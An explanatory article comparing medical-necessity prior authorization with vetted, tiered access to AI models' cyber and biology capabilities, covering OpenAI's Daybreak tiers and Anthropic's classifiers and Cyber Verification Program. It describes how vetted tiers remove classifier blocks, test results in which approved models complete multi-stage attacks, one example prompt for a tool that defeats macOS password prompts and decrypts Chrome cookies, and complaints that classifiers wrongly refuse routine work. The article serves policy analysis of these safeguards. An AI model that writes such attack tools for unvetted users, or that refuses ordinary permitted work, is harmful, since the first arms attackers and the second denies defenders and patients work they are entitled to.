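# What medical necessity review teaches about tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

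## Medical necessity review and vetted access to AI models

Health insurers in the United States generally pay only for care that meets the standard of medical necessity in the patient's policy. For expensive or risky treatments, they often decide in advance whether they will pay, a process called prior authorization. Insurers and their regulators have decades of experience with it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government began making similar decisions about AI. The strongest AI models can help people find and exploit flaws in software, and some of their biological abilities could help someone build a weapon. The companies therefore block these abilities for most customers and open them to people they have checked, which is called vetted access.

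Doctors commonly ask insurers to approve an MRI scan of the lower spine for a patient with back pain. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's policy for this scan, *MRI Lumbar Spine*, usually requires the doctor's notes to show that at least six weeks of treatment without surgery, within the last six months, failed to help. The treatment must combine something active, such as physical therapy, with something passive, such as medication. A patient who exercised at home needs a written exercise plan and a later note on whether they completed it. The six-week rule does not apply if the doctor finds a new neurological problem, such as weakness in a leg.

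Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. If a tester asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for code that would prove a flaw in a client's server is exploitable, and an automated safeguard blocks the request, the tester's firm can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to lift the block. A small firm without an industry accreditation must have at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. It must also supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The firm needs a second approval to use the model on clients' systems.

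The insurer's reviewer does not examine the patient's back, and Anthropic's reviewer cannot know what the tester will do with the code. Both have to judge a stranger's need from documents, most of which come from the person seeking approval. Anthropic tries to rely less on those documents by asking for links it can check itself, such as an entry in a certification directory, and it warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

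### What "medically necessary" means

By statute, Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers care only if it is "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury" or improves how a malformed body part works. The Social Security Administration's *HI 00620.010 Services Not Reasonable and Necessary* (1989) repeats the wording. Medicare's contractors have turned the phrase into working tests. One contractor's tests, given in PDAC's *Reasonable and Necessary*, include whether qualified staff ordered the service, whether the setting suits the patient, and whether the service meets the medical need without exceeding it.

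Private insurers write longer definitions. In BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Medically Necessary or Medical Necessity*, a service qualifies if a practitioner "exercising prudent clinical judgment" would provide it to prevent, diagnose or treat an illness or injury. It must also follow generally accepted standards of medical practice, suit the patient in type, amount, place and duration, and not be mainly for anyone's convenience. Finally, it must be "not more costly than an alternative service" that is at least as likely to work. Cigna, another large insurer, uses much the same language, and a Connecticut statute, reprinted by FindLaw, requires insurers to include a definition of this kind in group policies.

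A definition this loose settles few cases by itself. "Generally accepted standards" does not specify how many weeks of physical therapy should come before a scan. Insurers therefore have reviewers check requests against written rules, called criteria, which differ between insurers. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana requires four weeks of failed treatment where the South Carolina insurer requires six, but it also requires that the patient be a candidate for surgery or for a procedure such as a spinal injection. A candidate for surgery with five weeks of failed therapy could therefore qualify in Louisiana but not in South Carolina. Some insurers have nearly identical rules, though. The South Carolina policy matches, almost line by line, a guideline from Evolent, a contractor that writes imaging criteria. So in practice, whoever writes the criteria makes much of the decision.

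### From the doctor's order to the last appeal

The *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), from the state insurance regulators' national association (NAIC), describes four stages of prior authorization: submission, review, decision and appeal. Insurers are most likely to require approval for services that are costly or risky, or that doctors use in very different ways. Typical examples are advanced scans, specialty drugs, elective surgery and wheelchairs.

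The doctor's office first sends the insurer the order and the patient's records. According to USC, whose physicians deal with these requests, the insurer wants the patient's medical history, symptoms, test results that support the diagnosis, and treatments already tried. Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews* warns doctors that missing documents may lead to a denial.

A nurse, another trained employee or a piece of software then checks the file against the criteria. Larry Hsu, medical director of an insurer in Hawaii, told HMP Global Learning Network, a trade publisher, that non-clinicians usually see a request first and can approve it by following procedure. Kaiser Permanente instead starts with clinical specialists, who pass any request they cannot approve to a physician, pharmacist or psychiatrist, according to its *Prior authorization and utilization review*.

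In Medicare Advantage, the branch of Medicare that private insurers run, denying care takes more authority than approving it. A plan may not deny care as medically unnecessary until a physician or another suitably qualified professional has reviewed the case. The federal regulation, in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires the reviewer to hold a current license. A newer rule, which the trade publication RACmonitor explains in *The Crux of Criteria*, bars plans from denying care based on a criteria tool alone and requires the reviewer to have expertise relevant to the service. These requirements reserve the scarcest and most expensive judgment for decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient.

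Before or after a denial, the doctor who ordered the scan may argue the case in a "peer-to-peer" call with a doctor who works for the insurer. The American Medical Association (AMA) accuses insurers of using these calls to delay and deny approvals. The call is still useful because it is the only stage at which the reviewer can ask the requester a question and get an immediate answer.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out the federal rules in *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2024). An insurer has 15 calendar days to answer a request for prior authorization, or at most 72 hours if the case is urgent. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons, describe the criteria it applied, offer a free copy of them, and tell the patient what further information would help. The patient then has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which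 the insurer normally decides within 30 days if the care has not yet happened. According to *Prior Authorization FAQs* from AHIP, the insurers' trade association, the appeal goes to a physician who took no part in the first decision.

If the insurer still refuses, the patient can ask for external review, an appeal decided by someone independent of the insurer. An accredited review organization gets the case by random draw, rotation or another impartial method, and it cannot have financial or professional ties to either side. It has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and its decision binds the insurer. The insurer pays for the review, and any fee to the patient cannot exceed $25. The National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2025) notes that in Medicare Advantage, a case goes to external review automatically after the internal appeal. For a non-urgent request,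 the three deadlines add up to 90 days, not counting the time the patient takes to file.

Few requests reach that stage. An AHIP survey of insurers, cited in the NAIC paper, put approval rates at 97% for medical services and 90% for prescription drugs. Among plans in Pennsylvania's individual insurance market, patients filed 3,156 internal appeals against about 2.1 million denied claims, roughly one for every 680 denials, and insurers reversed 48% of the denials that patients appealed. The Pennsylvania figures cover all denied claims, not only prior authorization denials, and patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the 48% isn't an error rate for denials as a whole. The figures do show that a right of appeal corrects few denials when almost nobody uses it.

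### Dual-use capabilities, KYC checks and tiers

Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A defender finds a flaw to repair it, while an intruder finds it to break in, and a prompt alone does not reveal whether its author is legitimate. BreachLock (2026), a penetration testing firm that joined Anthropic's program, gives this as the reason the program exists. Anthropic built a classifier, an automated system that blocks requests it rates as dangerous, and applied it to everyone by default. The insurer's screen works the other way round, since it can approve a scan without a physician's review but, in Medicare Advantage, cannot deny one. The classifier blocks requests first, and users are reviewed later, if they apply.

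That review has two parts. The first is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which confirms who a customer is and which the AI companies took from banking. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* includes a company version, called "Know Your Business". A KYC check resembles an insurer's check that a patient has coverage, since it comes first and doesn't establish need. In the second part, the reviewer assesses need by looking at the work itself. OpenAI limits its cybersecurity program to authorized defensive work on systems that the applicant owns or has explicit permission to test. That test is narrower than medical necessity. It has no clause about cost, and it depends on permission from a third party, the system's owner, which has no real counterpart in a request for a scan.

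Approved applicants receive different levels of access, called tiers, each with its own evidence requirements and permitted uses. OpenAI's lower cybersecurity tier is for work such as analyzing malicious software and checking repairs. Its higher tier also covers penetration testing and writing attack code, and requires stronger verification. Health insurers do something roughly similar when they allow a routine X-ray without review but ask for documentation before an MRI.

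The idea is older than these programs. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that AI developers should consider more than which information to publish. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can choose who uses it and for what, watch for abuse, offer different levels of access to different kinds of user, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by sorting uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, and those it judged case by case. Shevlane compared AI developers to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen each order in case the customer is making a weapon.

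A year later, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checking identities at a different point. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommends that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train an advanced model, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile. The proposal covers people who build models and leaves the use of finished models for later work. The 2026 programs check the identities of users.

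Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access gives power to companies with a commercial interest in the outcome and little accountability for it. Shevlane's answer was that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Health insurance has faced a similar objection, because an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan keeps the money. The main legal safeguard against this is external review.

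### Two kinds of error

Any reviewer who works from documents will sometimes get it wrong, and can do so in two directions.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The request meets the rules or is legitimate** | Correct approval | **Wrong denial.** The patient waits, pays or goes without; the tester's client keeps a flaw that nobody found |
| **The request breaks the rules or is not legitimate** | **Wrong approval.** The insurer pays for a useless scan; an intruder gets expert help | Correct denial |

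A denial is wrong if the request met the rules or was legitimate, so a reviewer can apply the rules perfectly and still wrongly turn away someone with a real need. The South Carolina policy still requires the six weeks of treatment from a patient whose therapy office has closed. Similarly, a testing firm with honest clients that registered ten months ago would fall short of the one-year mark on Anthropic's list for small firms. Fixing either case would require rewriting the criteria, since retraining the reviewers would not help.

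People harmed by a wrong denial know about it. The National Health Law Program describes a young woman in Virginia with a painful nerve disease whose plan refused an expensive blood treatment as not medically necessary. Her parents took tens of thousands of dollars out of their retirement savings to pay for it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had turned them down after they passed its identity check, although Anthropic's program had accepted them immediately. Support staff reportedly said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a software bug, but a patient in that position would have had a right to written reasons and an appeal.

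A wrong approval is the approval of a request that did not meet the rules or was not legitimate. Nobody appeals a wrong approval, so it is found only if someone looks for it, and appeal statistics, which make up much of the evidence on medical review, provide almost no information about it. The harm also differs greatly between the two fields. In insurance it is mostly financial, though needless tests and treatments can also injure patients. The NAIC paper reports an estimate by the actuarial firm Milliman, working for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, that dropping prior authorization could add between $43 billion and $63 billion a year to commercial premiums. Insurers have an interest in a high estimate, but even if this one is right, the cost is spread across millions of policyholders. Wrongly approving a single AI user could lead to an attack on a hospital network or, with biological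 capabilities, to something much worse.

Companies and governments can apply some findings about medical review to AI access more readily than others, because a mistake does a different amount of harm in each setting. If two qualified reviewers often disagree about the same file, that is a warning for anyone who judges strangers from documents, however much harm a mistake would do. A finding that insurers could safely approve more requests with less checking needs much more care before anyone applies it to a model that can write attack code.

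## OpenAI's trusted access programs for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted access program for security work, on February 5, 2026. The program accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability on its risk scale, the Preparedness Framework. Classifiers monitored the model's traffic and sent risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2, an older and weaker model. OpenAI admitted in *Cyber Safety* that this would sometimes reroute harmless work. Developers could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, and a business could request access for its whole team. At the time, OpenAI hoped very few people would need to join.

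By April, OpenAI was planning for thousands of participants. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced additional tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest ones. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. Two days later, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations to sign up, including Bank of America, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave the model to the US and British government institutes that test AI systems.

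### Why OpenAI checks users instead of withholding the model

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) starts from the dual-use problem. A rule that stops an intruder from asking the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" also stops a defender from asking the same. OpenAI also expected other developers to release many models with similar abilities soon, including some that anyone could download. If so, withholding its model would slow defenders down while delaying attackers only briefly.

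In April OpenAI added an argument about fairness, writing that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and would rely on "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it could automate over time. Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. At the time, Anthropic was limiting its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations.

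An identity check doesn't establish what an applicant will do, but it can deter misuse because OpenAI knows whom to cut off or report. The criteria are also less objective than the April post suggests. OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." An ID document can't establish that, and an honest student might do badly on it. The phrase is about as loose as "generally accepted standards" in an insurance policy, but insurers supplement their phrase with written criteria that include specific numbers of weeks. OpenAI names two security key models that it does not accept, but it is vague about how much defensive work is enough.

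### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. On August 10 it divided access into two tiers under Daybreak, its line of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for people who simulate attacks or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

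The Blue and Red tiers loosen different safeguards. Classifiers outside the model can block a request before the model answers, and the model is also trained to decline some requests. When the tiers launched, Blue removed the classifier blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model first released to 20 government-approved partners. Red added access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to decline fewer requests.

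OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue approval made almost no difference on these requests. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test is weak evidence of how Blue affects the everyday defensive tasks it is meant for, and OpenAI gave no matching figure for those.

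One of the published prompts asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to websites, so the tool would be as useful to a thief as to a penetration tester. The prompt doesn't mention a client, permission or a reason, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. So in the Red tier, vetting applicants has to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent for everyone else.

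The models in these programs kept getting more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from September 3, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first "Critical" model for cyber capability. Given suitable tools, Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released it broadly anyway, with stronger protections. GPT-6 Cyber, the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, followed on November 5. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use these exploits to take full control of it. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better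 performance — and safety guardrails*, OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them. An attacker whom OpenAI had wrongly approved for access would have kept the flaws secret.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered the following access. "Reduced refusals" means that approved users face fewer blocks on security work, though some remain.

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
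|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only, until February 2027 in the API |
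| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can now apply only for Blue. This gives them reduced refusals on the models in the top row, but they use the newer general models with the same safeguards as everyone else. In August OpenAI had said that approved individuals could also have Red, and a few still do as exceptions. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and Shao reported in November that it was expanding early tests of this to more organizations and individual researchers.

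### How an application works

An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, switch on a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and have a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that the account's owner is present. OpenAI first required the key from September 1, then moved the deadline for existing users to October 1. Applicants can start the identity check, run by the verification company Persona, only after meeting these requirements. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government ID, a know-your-customer (KYC) check and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The ID ties a real person to the account, and the key makes it harder for a thief to take the account over.

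Applicants must also commit to authorized defensive work. OpenAI may ask which defensive tasks they plan to do, but it doesn't require individuals to submit anything like the redacted test report that Anthropic requests from small firms.

Organizations go through a longer process. They fill in an intake form, and Persona emails their contact to complete the "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself and decides whether to grant Blue access, Red access or both. An organization with Red access must require its staff to log in through a single company system. It needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and by default its software can reach that model through the API only from internet addresses the organization has registered. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval.

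After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then switch it on before sending a request, and software that calls the newer models directly must specify Daybreak in each request. The Codex switch is off by default, and the standard safeguards apply until the user turns it on. OpenAI reviews the applicant once, whereas an insurer reviews each scan separately. The user then decides which later requests need the looser rules, with classifiers and monitoring as a backstop.

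Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only an organization's internal work. OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services," so a firm that sells penetration tests needs to use a separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and NCC Group among the partners. Partners can use the models for their clients, who never get direct access. A hospital could benefit from Red through its security contractor without going through OpenAI's checks itself, provided the contractor keeps to the agreed limits.

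### Biology: vetting the institution

OpenAI has treated its models as highly capable in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its biology programs are for institutions and have no individual route like the one into Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organization, and the research must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI also asks the organization to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access (such as periodic access reviews and background checks), and a named person responsible for watching for such abuse. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access.

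These demands suit the danger, because a biologist with a real passport and job could still misuse the model, and a laboratory that checks on its own staff might notice before OpenAI does. But much of the evidence consists of boxes that the applicant ticks. OpenAI can ask for documents, treats false statements as a breach of contract, and can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. It doesn't say how often it checks whether a laboratory's controls exist.

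The Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved scientists get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for another group of vetted users. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefense missions. It also sponsors access for developers of defensive tools, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Academic groups, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world can apply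 if their projects have a clear public benefit. This test is demanding because much legitimate biology research has no particular defensive purpose.

### Verification errors

In August, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals it had already approved, writing that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process. It called this "our error," apologized, and invited people to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. It is unclear from the explanation whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check or removed people who had passed it.

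One user reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their access disappeared without notice after more than a month of normal use. Support staff confirmed the technical problem and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible. Support said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Two other people in the thread reported similar problems.

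The security researcher whom OpenAI refused after a successful identity check wrote in the forum post that they work for a large company but wanted access for their own research. The page kept showing a message to retry, but OpenAI's staff told them that the program allowed neither retries nor appeals. A coworker on the same team got access after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected that OpenAI refused them because they had earlier applied by mistake through the route for organizations. If this one user's account is accurate, two people with similar qualifications got opposite results for a reason unrelated to their work.

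The security rules have also caused problems. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been a member since April explains that their work email address wasn't eligible for the stricter login setting. At support's suggestion, they opened an account with a personal address and passed the identity check again, but were refused. People post on a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these complaints can't show how common such failures are.

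### The dispute over Daybreak data

OpenAI wants to see what approved users do. In April it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on "zero data retention," an arrangement under which it does not store a customer's requests. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI began telling members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models," including their safeguards against misuse, even if users had set their accounts not to share data. Security researchers objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses.

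Matin replied that members could still opt out of training. He said the company would use the data only to prevent abuse and had meant the message to make that clear. But the original message did mention improving models, so the users had not simply misread it. The distinction between training and monitoring for abuse matters because monitoring is one of the few ways to catch a wrong approval after the fact, and users who think it helps a competitor have reason to take their work elsewhere.

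### Recourse and refusal figures

A refused Daybreak applicant has much less recourse than a patient whose insurer refuses a scan. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals of verification. By November, it allowed applicants to try again if the verification page offered another attempt. People who lost access because of their plan or security settings can fix the problem and reapply. Support staff still cannot overrule a refusal or tell applicants which check they failed. They can look into individual blocked requests from approved users, who therefore have more recourse than applicants.

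Some of this silence is reasonable, because an explanation would help an impostor as much as an honest applicant. But that risk doesn't explain why a second person can't review the file, since an insurer's appeal reviewer can reverse a decision without telling the patient how the company detects fraud.

OpenAI reports to one decimal place how often its models complete a test prompt, but its Daybreak help pages and August announcement don't include how many people have applied, how many it has refused, or how many refusals it later reversed. Insurers have an interest in reporting a high approval rate, but outsiders can at least dispute their figure of 97% for medical services. Without any figure from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell whether the forum complaints come from a few applicants or a large share of them.

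## Anthropic's classifiers and Cyber Verification Program

Anyone can pay to use Anthropic's general models, but most security work requires Anthropic's approval. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as conservative and states that they "block most cyber work." Customers can still use the models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. People whose jobs go beyond these tasks must apply.

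### The four categories

Anthropic explained its blocking rules in July, when it restored Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended in June because of a US government order. Fable 5 is a general model built on the same underlying system as Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organizations. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

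| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
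| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network during a test. Anthropic prohibits it anyway because the help benefits attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk category covers the ordinary steps of a penetration test, which are legitimate only if the system's owner permits them. A classifier can't check for that permission, so Anthropic planned to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

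The rule on finding flaws depends partly on what competitors' models can do. If only Fable can find a certain kind of flaw, searching for it counts as high-risk. Once many widely available models can find it, Anthropic considers it better to let Fable find and fix it too. The list of blocked requests can therefore shrink without a change to the written rule, provided Anthropic keeps testing other models and retraining its classifiers. By contrast, the six-week rule for back scans changes only when someone revises the policy.

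Anthropic doesn't always follow its own categories closely. In July it classed taking malware apart as benign use. By October it was warning that classifiers on its general models might interrupt malware analysis, and it told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin includes most of the blocked low-risk requests and some benign ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

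Suppose, as an invented example, that users send 10,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 400 honest ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 95 harmful requests and 1,400 honest ones. The wider margin prevents five wrong approvals but causes 1,000 more wrong denials, or 200 for each additional harmful request stopped. An insurer that refused 200 necessary scans to avoid paying for one useless scan would be hard to defend, but the same ratio could be reasonable if the one harmful request might shut down a hospital's network.

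Anthropic hasn't published the real figures, but it said the classifier it added before Fable 5 returned would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that it would otherwise have to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now see far fewer blocks, but professional work in virology or drug design is still blocked.

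A classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones can reduce wrong denials without allowing more wrong approvals. Anthropic credits this kind of improvement for the 85%, but it says only that the new version still "generally" catches dangerous content and gives no figure for what it misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

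### Complaints about blocked routine work

When a Fable user's request is blocked, the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the system shows a notice and passes the request to a weaker model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Because the user usually still gets an answer, a mistaken block is milder than an insurer's refusal to pay, although it can come in the middle of a task and without review by a person.

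Complaints began in April, when Anthropic added real-time classifiers to Claude Opus 4.7. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red teamer, who simulates attacks to test defenses, describes being blocked by them and argues that AI agents help red teams research and write test code much faster. When a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) tried to discuss a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that was targeting Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the tool blocked the request and linked to the verification program.

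After Fable 5 launched in June, The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who found that Fable switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which Famulare had typed only "hello." The Register also points out that with 18 to 30 million users, blocking even a small share of them produces many complaints, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate.

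That month an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible." On a separate issue, the spokesperson apologized that Anthropic had at first hidden its limits on requests about developing advanced AI models.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, but only in the three areas where it says its false positive rates are lowest. These include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that the cyber classifiers wrongly block requests more often.

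In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026), a German researcher who reports security flaws to the people responsible for the systems, writes that a block interrupted a September session that involved no offensive security work, and that earlier blocks had come up during work to track down an operating system bug. Van de Meer still thinks Anthropic is right and would have worried more if there were no block at all.

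### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first shared its strongest cyber model with organizations it chose itself. On April 7 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other launch partners, and to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also commits up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, for a total of roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new organizations are based in more than 15 countries, and some run power, water or health systems.

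According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of judging strangers, since the identity of a company like Apple is not in doubt. But it excludes skilled independent testers and can't be extended very far. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools.

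The choice of members also affects competition. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller rivals had no access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in an industry that used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure.

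Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The number comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of the 26,153 findings in a separate company dataset as fixed. If repairs are the bottleneck, turning away one more honest bug hunter may do less harm than the discovery figures suggest.

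### The three tiers

The original Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic introduced in April alongside Glasswing, had one level of access and didn't include Mythos. Van de Meer had to show a government ID, answer questions about the intended work, and provide publicly checkable evidence, such as a blog and public profiles. In an approval email that one recipient posted, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted the default block on "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" all at once.

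On October 6 Anthropic merged the two programs and split access into three tiers. Glasswing members move into the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
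| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a testing record | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

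All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A lone bug hunter with Defense Access can therefore use the same model as a bank's red team, but behind stricter classifiers. OpenAI's Daybreak Red, by contrast, also gives access to models trained to refuse less. Anthropic bans some activity in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything for which the user states a malicious purpose.

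Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Todd reports that the classifiers on the general model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as with no safeguards. For attacks like these, an approved red teamer is effectively using an unprotected model, so the review of applicants matters a great deal. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't show how often Defense Access interrupts honest defensive work.

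### What counts as proof

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name. This can be a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws; the authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams; or a testing accreditation such as CREST.

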